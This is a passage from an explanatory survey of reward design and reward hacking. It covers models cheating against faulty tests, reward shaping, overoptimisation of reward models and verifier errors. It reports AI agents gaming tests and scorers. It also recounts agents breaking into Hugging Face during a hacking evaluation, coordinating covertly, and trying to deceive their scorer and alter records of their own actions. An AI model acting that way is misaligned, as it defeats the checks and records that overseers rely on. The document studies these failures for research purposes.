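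The wording of the instructions mattered much more than in METR's test. On short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any test that contradicted the specification. On the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, a similar change lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end the task by asking for human help then cut the rate to 9%. The same option reduced o3's rate from 49% to 12%, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

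More recent models still differ widely in how often they cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested five of them on 20 small tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

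A small part of this was falsification in the strict sense. The three models that cheated did so 264 times, but they edited the test file in only 27 of those cases. In the rest, they changed their own program to satisfy the faulty test. Ozer and Nti point out that protecting the test files would not have stopped most of the cheating. An agent can exploit an error in a measurement even when the measurement is secure against tampering.

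They then added a short instruction that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable. None of the seven models they tried, including two added later, cheated in 280 further attempts. In its appeals, METR had not told o3 what to do if it couldn't succeed honestly, which may partly explain the difference, though the models and tasks also differed.

Under Ozer and Nti's original instructions, a task was accepted when all tests passed, but an honest program passed only four out of five. Cheating would raise an all-or-nothing reward from 0 to 1, but a reward equal to the pass rate only from 0.8 to 1. This is an argument for a linear reward when a few tests are faulty, although neither experiment tested it by varying the reward. GRPO would also remove this benefit, because it divides rewards by their spread.

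### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how their scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Mistakes in the benchmark made many of the agents' tasks impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for. Submitting those answers could have worked, but the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to deceive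 it and to alter the records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the records it examined.

A linear reward would have made no difference to an agent with an impossible task. The measure had only two values, so a linear reward and a threshold bonus were the same scheme, and honest work could never reach the higher value. The agents' mistaken belief also suggests that an extra check can shift falsification elsewhere, here from the answer to the record of how the agent found it.

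The economic models do not include the kind of cooperation these agents showed. A one-off effort that deters an agent working alone may not deter hundreds that can share what one of them discovers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others, which a model where each agent pursues only its own reward would not have predicted.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the records, though METR says these systems were often unreliable. They also say their data missed a small part of the activity. Their account of the agents' motives rests partly on the agents' written reasoning, which is unusually direct evidence but not proof.

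### Reward shape or a secure measurement?

Once falsifying the measurement takes almost no effort, the shape of the reward matters only if honest work can earn nearly as much as a forgery. A cap can make the two rewards nearly equal on tasks the agent can already do fairly well. A linear reward can do so when only a few tests are wrong, because it gives honest work most of the credit. Neither helps on tasks that are too hard for the agent.

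In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models on difficult programming problems, with a pass-or-fail reward from a checker that the models could fool. A stricter checker measured real success but didn't affect the reward. When the prompt described the first checker's weaknesses, the pass rate on that checker rose during training while the pass rate on the stricter one stayed near zero. Forbidding the models to exploit the weaknesses delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it.

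In another version, the prompt didn't mention the weaknesses, and the models had learned about the testing software from documents earlier in their training. The rewarded pass rate again rose above the strict one in all four models. Hu and colleagues didn't train any models on the strict checker, so we don't know how much real skill those models would have gained. But a model that tried the same tricks on the strict checker would have received no reward for them, whatever the shape of the reward function.

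Zhong and colleagues reduced successful cheating almost to zero by hiding the tests, but the agents then did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored honest performance. This helped most with models that cheated mainly by editing tests, but it didn't stop agents from fitting their programs to a faulty test.

A designer can also look for falsification and punish it. If she catches it with probability p and deducts P, the agent loses pP on average, which is another one-off loss. With a 50% chance of detection, a deduction of 100 gives an expected loss of 50, enough to cancel the gain from recording 200 instead of 100 in the linear example. But the chance of detection depends on how the agent falsifies. When Zhong and colleagues had other models look for cheating, these models caught 86–89% of it on the short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench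 tasks, and training an agent against such a detector favours the kinds of cheating it misses.

For that reason, METR suggests using detection to find and fix weaknesses in the scoring program instead of punishing the agent each time. A fix stops that form of falsification from working again, but the designer still has to discover the next one.

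## Which bonuses for progress cannot be exploited?

An agent learns little from an all-or-nothing reward when success is rare. If a coding agent fully repairs a program in one attempt out of a hundred, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success to learn from. Designers therefore often add small rewards for steps that tend to come before success, such as finding the faulty file, calling a search tool or setting out the reasoning in a requested format. Researchers call this reward shaping. The agent receives these bonuses for progress whatever it produces in the end, whereas threshold and linear bonuses depend on the final output.

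### An agent that never finishes

Suppose an agent drives round a track. It gets a reward of 10 for finishing, which ends the run, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every pass through a checkpoint. A lap back to the checkpoint takes four steps. The discount factor, γ, is 0.99, so a reward loses 1% of its value for each step the agent waits.

An agent at the checkpoint, one step from the finish, can earn 10 immediately. If it circles instead, it earns 1 on the fourth step, the eighth, the twelfth and so on:

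0.99³ + 0.99⁷ + 0.99¹¹ + … = 0.99³/(1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 24.6.

The best policy never finishes. A bonus below about 0.4 would make finishing better, but that limit depends on the length of the lap and the discount factor γ. The limit falls to 0.04 when γ is 0.999, and without discounting, any positive bonus makes it better never to finish.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into such a loop when they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account and gives a small example of the problem. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the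 goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If every move forward earns an extra 3, a move forward and a move back together earn 1, so the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating them forever. Deducting 3 for each move back brings the total for the pair to −2, the same as without the bonus.

The boat race from the start of this account also has a loop. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon in the game CoastRunners where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which fits only loosely because the targets were part of the game's own scoring system. Even without the loop, the agent would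 still have needed an incentive to finish the race.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot create such loops. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, she adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

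to the reward. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays the gain back when it leaves.

To prove that this is safe, take any path through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and add up the discounted bonuses:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to every potential between the two ends, which leaves

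γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the run ends, the designer sets the potential of the end state to zero. If it goes on forever, γ^T Φ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows, as long as the potentials are bounded. Either way, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state.

This holds for every path, so it also holds on average when moves have random outcomes. The bonus changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal (*Reward Shaping*, course notes, 2023). The bonus also counts as unhackable under Skalse and colleagues' strict test, because no change of policy can raise the return with the bonus while lowering the return without it.

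On the track, suppose the checkpoint has a potential of 1 and everywhere else has 0. Leaving the checkpoint gives a bonus of −1, and returning gives 0.99, which is discounted to about 0.96 because it comes later. Each lap loses about 0.04, and an endless series of laps adds up to −1. Finishing at once also gives −1 in bonuses, so it still beats endless laps by 10.

A well-chosen potential makes learning faster. If Φ(s) is the most the agent can still earn from s, the best move in any state has an expected reward, including the bonus, of exactly zero, and every worse move has a negative one. The agent then needs to look only one step ahead. Nobody knows these values in advance, but a rough estimate may be enough. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 per step, and about a fifth of its moves go in a random direction. Ng, Harada and Russell used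 minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential, and they report that shaping can substantially reduce learning time.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that learners that estimate each action's value make the same updates whether they receive the bonus or instead start with the potentials added to their estimates. For these learners, the bonus acts as an initial guess that experience can correct.

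### Why the form is necessary in an unknown environment

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other added bonus may lead to a worse policy unless the designer assumes more about the environment.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting, using an intuition about loops from Brown University teaching slides (2024). Suppose the bonuses around a loop add up to 2. If the original reward deducts 1 for each lap, the agent still gains 1 per lap and keeps circling. If the bonuses add up to −2, the agent avoids the loop even if the original reward adds 1 for each lap. To prevent both problems, the bonuses around every loop must add up to zero.

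A potential function follows from this. Any two routes from state A to state B must have the same total bonus, because each forms a loop with the same route back to A. Fix A and call that total Φ(B). The bonus for a single move from s to s′ must then be Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the formula above with γ = 1. This argument works only if a route back exists. The original proof also makes an assumption about which moves are possible, and *Reward Shaping* mentions later work that weakens that assumption.

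This theorem is a robustness result for bonuses, as Carroll's is for contracts. It applies when the designer doesn't know where the agent's actions lead, much as Carroll's applies when the principal doesn't know what else the agent can do. But Carroll's theorem gives the scheme with the best worst case, while this one gives the bonuses that never change the best policy.

A designer who knows the environment has more bonuses to choose from. If every route to the finish passes the checkpoint exactly once, a bonus of 1 for passing it can't be collected repeatedly and, without discounting, adds the same amount to every completed run. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) gives the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

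### What the theorem leaves open

Adding a potential-based bonus does not change the ranking of policies, so any flaws in the original reward remain. For example, if the designer rewards passed tests and the agent can forge them, forging remains the best policy.

Errors in the potential are less serious. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes advantage of this by learning the potential from a small vision-language model's preferences between pairs of images. A poor judgement by the model may slow the agent or send it exploring in the wrong place, but it can't make a useless behaviour optimal.

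The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best policy. It compares total returns, but an algorithm that credits each action only with the rewards that soon follow it may count the bonus for reaching the checkpoint and miss the later deduction that cancels it. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) adds a shaping reward for varied answers and warns that a model may over-exploit it even though the best policy is unchanged. The method therefore caps the bonus and gives it only for correct answers.

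In language-model training, bonuses based on a potential can change which policy is best if the finished response's potential is not set to zero. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applies the potential formula to a model's reasoning, using another model's score for the reasoning so far as the potential. The question has a potential of zero, but the finished response keeps its score, so the bonuses add up to that score instead of cancelling. The paper claims that the best policy is unaffected. But suppose the score controls a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. A method that is always right but scores close to 0 then earns about 0.9, which is less than the roughly 0.95 earned by a method that is right 95% of the time and scores close to 1.

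Setting the potential to zero at the end would restore the theorem, but it would also make the bonus useless in GRPO unless the algorithm gives credit to individual steps. All attempts at the same task start from the same prompt, so without discounting they get the same total bonus. If each attempt receives a single total reward, subtracting the group's average removes that bonus.

### Rewarding reasoning steps and format

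Many designers of language models use bonuses without this protection. Some train a process reward model, which scores each step of another model's reasoning, and add up the scores. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that a model trained this way produced more steps that looked like thinking, because they scored well, but didn't solve the problem. When training instead compared each step's score with the average step score of other responses, the model learned to put its whole answer into one enormous step. The paper proposes using the lowest step score instead of the sum, so that adding high-scoring steps doesn't increase the reward.

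Models can also exploit a reward based on the average step score. In one version of the reward in *ScalePRM* (2025), this average counted for 40%, and models split simple operations into many tiny steps. Suppose three steps out of four are correct, for an average of 0.75. Splitting each correct step into ten raises the average to 30/31, or 0.97, which adds about 0.09 to the total reward even though the mistake remains. Under another version, the models put the entire solution into one step to get a perfect score of one out of one.

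A format bonus causes the most trouble on hard problems. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives this for rewards that score a well-formatted wrong answer above a badly formatted answer but below a correct one. For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1, a well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.1, and a badly formatted answer earns 0. If a model gets 1% of answers right and formats half of its answers properly, including all the correct ones, formatting every answer properly would raise its average reward by 0.05, while doubling its success rate would raise it by only 0.009.

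### Rewarding tool calls

An agent rewarded only for answers may stop using its tools, even if its designers want it to use them. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that in models that answer questions about images, tool use fell towards zero under standard training while accuracy improved. With a bonus for successful tool use, the share of attempts that called a tool rose from about 20% to 100%.

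A bonus for tool calls can encourage harmful calls even when it requires a correct answer. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for responses that both called a crop-and-zoom tool and gave the correct answer. Compared with training on correct answers alone, the bonus increased both the benefit and the harm from tool calls. The harm is unsurprising because a correct answer earns a reward of 1.1 with a call and 1 without. An agent that is right 90% of the time without the tool therefore earns more by calling it, even if its accuracy drops to 82%.

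*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two tool rewards in an early stage of training. Rewarding any tool call led to a very large number of calls, many of them redundant. When the reward depended on the answer, the agent made few calls and explored less. Models that went through the full early stage still made about three to five calls per question later, when they were rewarded only for accuracy. The paper describes this as a lasting way of reasoning, not reward hacking, but the number of calls alone is not enough to tell a useful skill from a habit.

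A penalty avoids the loop in which an agent repeats an action to collect its bonus. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a judge model decides whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent loses 0.5 reward for each unnecessary one. Necessary calls earn nothing extra, so the agent can't collect reward by making more of them. It could still learn to avoid a useful tool if the judge often marks necessary calls as unnecessary.

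### Making the agent show that it used the result

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that search for information to answer questions. Ma, Huang and colleagues define tool-call hacking as earning high reward through well-formed calls and correct answers without the agent's reasoning depending on what the tools return. Their main comparison is with DeepResearcher, an earlier method that rewards correct format and correct answers. When they retrained it with a larger set of tools, 94.6% of the agent's calls went to web search and 3.2% to the browser that reads the pages found. When they replaced tool results with the single word "content", the agent often continued as if it had found what it needed.

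The lopsided calls are weak evidence of hacking, because search results alone may answer many questions and the reward had no term for each extra call. The test with empty results is more convincing, though Ma and colleagues show only one short example and don't say how often this behavior occurred.

Their own method makes the agent state after each tool result whether it was helpful and, if so, cite the documents it used. The reward is the average of three terms:

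- **Citations.** Each step scores +1 if the statement and citations are valid and consistent, and −1 otherwise. The term is the average over steps.
- **Sensitivity to evidence.** The training program replaces cited documents with irrelevant ones and rewards the agent for becoming less confident that they helped. If the agent had called the results unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in confidence.
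- **The answer.** Early in training, this term mostly rewards answers that the cited evidence supports. As accuracy improves, it shifts towards rewarding correct answers.

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on two question sets, HotpotQA and 2Wiki, and tested it on these and five others. Another model judged the answers. The table gives some of the scores, and its middle column shows the retrained DeepResearcher.

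| Questions | Fine-tuning on examples only | DeepResearcher, more tools | Proof-of-Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 45.5 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| 2Wiki | 41.9 | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| MuSiQue (not used in training) | 12.4 | 26.5 | 34.1 |
| PopQA (not used in training) | 41.4 | 54.5 | 61.2 |

Adding an irrelevant tool lowered the original DeepResearcher's score on biomedical questions from 38.9 to 31.8, but the new agent's only from 45.6 to 43.9. Before reinforcement learning, the new agent had also been trained on examples written by GPT-5. This training was not enough by itself, as the first column of scores shows, but it may account for part of the new agent's lead over DeepResearcher.

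The new reward still contains a small bonus for calling a tool. An agent that answers from memory gets 0 for citations, while one that makes a pointless call and honestly reports that it didn't help gets the full +1, which adds a third of a point to the final reward. Because the citation term is an average, further pointless calls add nothing.

### Phasing the bonus out

A designer can also use a bonus early on and then remove it. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes an agent trained to edit videos, with a judge scoring its process as well as the result. When the process score had a fixed weight, that score kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after the 30th update. On every type of task except Fine Cut, the agent ended up worse than one trained on outcomes alone. The authors suggest the agent may have overused the rewarded behaviours and run out of turns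 to complete the task.

Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. On Fine Cut, the agent then improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 when trained on outcomes alone. The right time to do this will differ between tasks, and the designer can find it only with an outcome measure she trusts.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment where the quality of the process can be computed exactly. The model decides whether a written policy authorises a request and cites its reasons. There are 124,416 possible contexts, and an exact checker can list every minimal set of reasons that justifies each decision. The researchers weaken this checker in seven ways, for example by ignoring the reasons or using an outdated policy, and train models against each weakened version while the exact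 checker scores every attempt. They report that an audit of the weakened checker, together with a short pilot run, predicts which kind of hacking will appear.

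## What do training experiments show about linear, capped and pass-or-fail rewards?

When nobody can write an exact checker, as for a summary or a chat reply, designers often train a second model to score the output. That score is the measure, m. The designer can use it unchanged, cap it, apply a nonlinear curve to it, or convert it to a pass or fail. Several experiments have compared these options on language models, but few changed only the shape of the reward.

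### How comparisons become a score

To make a reward model, the designer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt and asks people which they prefer. She then trains the model to give each response a score, r, so that the chance of people preferring response A to response B is

1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

This formula is the Bradley–Terry model, and its S-shaped curve is a sigmoid. A response that leads another by 2 points should win 88% of comparisons, and one that leads by 5 should win 99.3%. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave them unchanged.

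A reward equal to the score is linear in m, but a point isn't always worth the same to people. Raising a lead from 5 points to 10 adds less than one percentage point to the predicted win rate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the score as a surrogate for the user's real utility, which agents exploit by writing repetitive, overly long or stylistically exaggerated text that scores well but that people judge poorly.

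### Pushing too hard on a learned score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gave this problem its usual name, overoptimisation, and a way to measure it. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its preferences. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

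*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve as

R = d(a − b·ln d),

where R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the policy's KL distance from the reference policy, and a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is back to zero when d is e times larger. A policy that drifts to about 7.4 times the best KL distance has therefore lost everything it gained. The 2024 paper found that the same curve fits methods that learn directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model, so removing the explicit score doesn't remove the problem.

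Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much comparison data it takes to support a given amount of optimisation. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. For each amount of data, they used the proxy to pick the best response from samples of up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any sample size. This peak grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 40%.

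In their theory, the KL distance that the data can support grows with ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, so each extra unit of distance takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. A designer who uses the score unchanged and optimizes harder will quickly run out of data.

The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M), and every formula fitted less closely when the researchers added noise by changing a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy.

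### Bending the score

One way to limit the pressure is to make further points worth less. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) treats a response as either good or not, and uses the logarithm of the probability that it is good as the reward. The resulting formula is ln σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the sigmoid, r is the response's original score and r_ref is the score of a reference response. Improving a bad response therefore raises the reward much more than improving a good one.

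The logarithm also helps when a designer adds two scores. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being helpful and a 90% chance of being harmless, while another has chances of 99% and 50%. If each score is the log-odds of being good, the totals are 4.4 and 4.6, so the second response scores higher despite its 50% chance of being harmful. If each score is instead the logarithm of the probability, the totals are −0.21 and −0.70, so the first response scores higher.

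*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the sigmoid itself, σ(r − r_ref), as the reward. This is the predicted chance that people would prefer the agent's response to the reference. The table compares this reward with the alternatives at different values of r − r_ref.

| Lead over the reference | Unchanged | Capped at 5 | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
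| −5 | −5 | −5 | −5.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 examples. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a partly written response will earn. Every version started from the same model and went through the data once. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged the results on two standard sets of prompts.

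| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate against the starting model, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score out of 10 | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 50% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Score unchanged | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Standardised by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
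| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

Training with the unchanged score made the model incoherent. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace and defence, it produced a stream of technical and aerospace words with almost no meaning.

### Was it the curve or the scale?

These results are weaker evidence against linear rewards than they seem, because two more rows of the table are also linear and their results differ widely. At any moment, standardising and rescaling both apply a straight line to the score, but standardising nearly destroyed the model, while rescaling came close to the best result. The lines differ mainly in steepness. If the scores follow a bell curve, 33,000 of them span about eight standard deviations, so the rescaled reward is about an eighth as steep as the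 standardised one. With the same KL penalty, the rescaled reward therefore puts much less pressure on the agent.

Fu and colleagues' other tests also suggest that scale matters a great deal. Raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score but improved the win rate, without changing the reward's shape. A lower fixed ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. The clipped reward in the table may have failed because its ceiling rose with the running mean as the agent inflated its scores.

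The sigmoid's curve may still help. During a second pass through the data, the win rate fell under the rescaled reward but held up under the sigmoid. The reward model's predictions matched the judge's verdicts fairly well up to a predicted win chance of about 80%, a lead of 1.4 points, and were less reliable above that. The sigmoid's slope is still 64% of its maximum at that lead and falls to 7% at a lead of 4 points, so it discourages further exaggeration only gradually.

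A better test of shape comes from Fu and colleagues' experiments with GRPO. Because GRPO cancels any change of scale, a sigmoid can make a difference only through its curve. Fu and colleagues tried this on four models, with GPT-5-nano as the judge:

- On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate under the unchanged score fell from about 68% to 52% during training. Under the sigmoid it ended near 62%.
- On Qwen3-4B-Base, the unchanged score did slightly better, with 84% against 81%.
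- On Gemma2-2B, both rewards remained stable.
- On Gemma2-9B, both showed mild hacking late in training.

The sigmoid helped much more under PPO. On Gemma2-9B, the win rate dropped to zero with the unchanged score, while training with the sigmoid stayed stable. Fu and colleagues think the sigmoid helps PPO mainly because very large rewards are hard for the critic to predict, and GRPO has no critic. If so, much of the benefit comes from fixing a problem specific to PPO's training method, not from changing the agent's incentives.

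The results also depend on when training stops. Fu and colleagues concede that the sigmoid does little to improve the best checkpoint reached during training. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, so the designer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment. The unchanged score therefore looks worse when the rewards are compared after one full pass through the data than when they are compared at their best checkpoints.

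GRPO may itself protect against scoring errors, because dividing by the group's spread removes information about how large a difference in reward was. That was a drawback when the reward measured true output, but it helps when the difference comes from a scoring error. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that GRPO resisted an extreme reward more consistently than two other algorithms, and attributes this to the division. GRPO still had a hacking rate of 48–53%, and one of the other algorithms did slightly better on larger models.

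### When a few errors are enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty cannot be relied on if very large scoring errors are common enough. A score is heavy-tailed if, under the reference policy, the probability of high scores falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Some policy then has an average score as high as you like and a KL distance from the reference as small as you like. If the errors are heavy-tailed but true value isn't, that policy can be no more useful than the reference.

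Suppose, for example, that ordinary responses score 0 and certain flawed responses, which are worth no more, score t. If the agent gives a flawed response with probability 10/t, its average score rises by 10 whatever t is. The table shows how far the agent must move from a reference policy to do this, when that policy gives a flawed response with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or e^(−t) (a light tail).

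| Score of the flawed response | How often the agent gives it | KL distance, heavy tail | KL distance, light tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 |

The agent can get the same gain with almost no penalty by choosing a rarer and more extreme error when the tail is heavy. With a light tail, the error's rarity offsets its size, and the distance stays near 10.

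A cap prevents this. If the reward stops at 20, the policy in the second row gains 0.02 instead of 10. To gain 10, the agent would have to give flawed responses half the time, which requires a KL distance of about 3.8 even if it uses the most common kind of flawed response that reaches the cap. The cap has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to the *average* score doesn't help, because the agent can still reach a high average through rare, enormous errors.

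The drawback of a cap is that the agent ignores real differences beyond it. Kwa and colleagues use the example of a trading agent, because trading profits really are heavy-tailed. To add some numbers, suppose one strategy makes 1 every day, while another makes 2 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 500 on the remaining day. The second strategy loses about 3 a day on average. But if the designer limits each day's reward to between −10 and 10, it appears to make 1.88 a day, so the agent prefers it to the first.

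It isn't clear that current reward models have this weakness. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, based on models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger one would score unusually high. Using the best text from that search in 1% of responses would raise the average score by about 0.02, with a KL distance of more than 13. A stronger search might find worse errors. But the theorem shows only that a harmful policy exists, not that training will reach it.

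Light-tailed errors don't make a score safe either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, and value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. But real training runs do overoptimise. Kwa and colleagues suggest this happens because the errors are related to value. For example, the features that fool a reward model may also make a response worse. The collapses in Fu and colleagues' experiments may have had this more ordinary cause.

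### Pass-or-fail rewards

A pass-or-fail reward gives an agent nothing extra for exaggerating beyond the pass mark. It can also keep noise out of training. Suppose eight equally good replies score between 6.1 and 6.3 because the reward model is slightly inconsistent. GRPO divides by that small spread, so it trains the agent on the noise as strongly as on a real difference. With a pass mark of 5, all eight replies pass and the agent learns nothing from them. But if they scored between 4.9 and 5.1, the same noise would determine which replies got the full reward.

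A pass-or-fail reward gives a wrong answer that passes the check the same score as a correct one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study what happens to these accepted errors in training in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. In one case they cite, models were asked to infer a general rule from labelled examples but instead listed each example's label. The checker accepted this because it only tested whether the labels were right.

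In theory, accepted errors shouldn't crowd out correct answers under a pass-or-fail reward. The best policy with a KL penalty makes every passing response to a given prompt more likely by the same factor, so the share of errors among accepted responses stays the same and correct answers become more common. A linear score instead raises the probability of responses with the largest errors the most.

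Moya and colleagues distinguish two ways actual training can depart from this. First, the agent learns from its own attempts, so the more often it makes an accepted error, the more often training reinforces it. Second, the agent can't adjust each response independently, so a change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may make accepted errors even more likely.

The first effect alone can make correct answers rarer while the average reward rises. Suppose an agent has only three possible responses, one correct, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected, and can adjust their probabilities freely. Moya and colleagues' formula then implies that errors become a larger share of the accepted responses whenever they already make up more than half. If the agent starts with 10% correct answers, 60% accepted errors and 30% rejected responses, training lowers the share of correct answers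 from the start. Moya and colleagues also saw reward rise and correctness fall when they trained a language model.

They also prove that no monitor can detect the problem from the training record alone, because the rewards, responses and updates would look the same if every accepted response were correct. The designer needs outside information, such as an audit of whether some accepted responses are actually correct. In their experiment, a correction based on such audits reversed the trend.

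Some designers add graded terms for good behaviour to a pass-or-fail reward for correctness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls the sum a linear reward because the terms are added together, not because the reward is linear in output. In its example, the total reward was still rising at step 1,302 while accuracy fell. The guide recommends rewarding behaviour only when the answer is correct. Wrong answers then earn nothing, but the agent can still give up some correct answers to earn more for behaviour on the rest, as it could with the tool-call bonus that required a correct answer.

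Pass-or-fail rewards also encourage guessing. An agent with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average if it answers and nothing if it admits that it doesn't know. Examiners discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. If the deduction is t/(1 − t), answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. For a t of 75%, the deduction is 3.

The designer can also ask the agent to state its confidence, c, with its answer. A reward that is linear in c doesn't work here. If the agent earns c when right and loses c when wrong, an agent with a 60% chance of being right earns most on average by claiming certainty. A curved penalty called the Brier score avoids this. It deducts (1 − c)² from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and c² from a reward of 0 for a wrong one. The expected deduction is smallest when c equals the real chance of being right, p, and the agent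 then averages p². At 60%, it earns 0.36 by stating 60% confidence and 0.2 by claiming certainty. It also earns more by becoming more accurate. If the checker accepts wrong answers, though, the agent learns to state its chance of passing rather than its chance of being right.

### Squaring the experiments with the contract theorems

The collapse under an unchanged score doesn't contradict Carroll's theorem, because that reward is linear in the score, m, and the theorem requires a reward linear in what the designer values, y. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the sigmoid may even come closer to meeting that requirement. They judged the agents mainly by how often their responses beat a reference model's, and the sigmoid estimates that probability, so it can be linear in y even though it is not linear in m.

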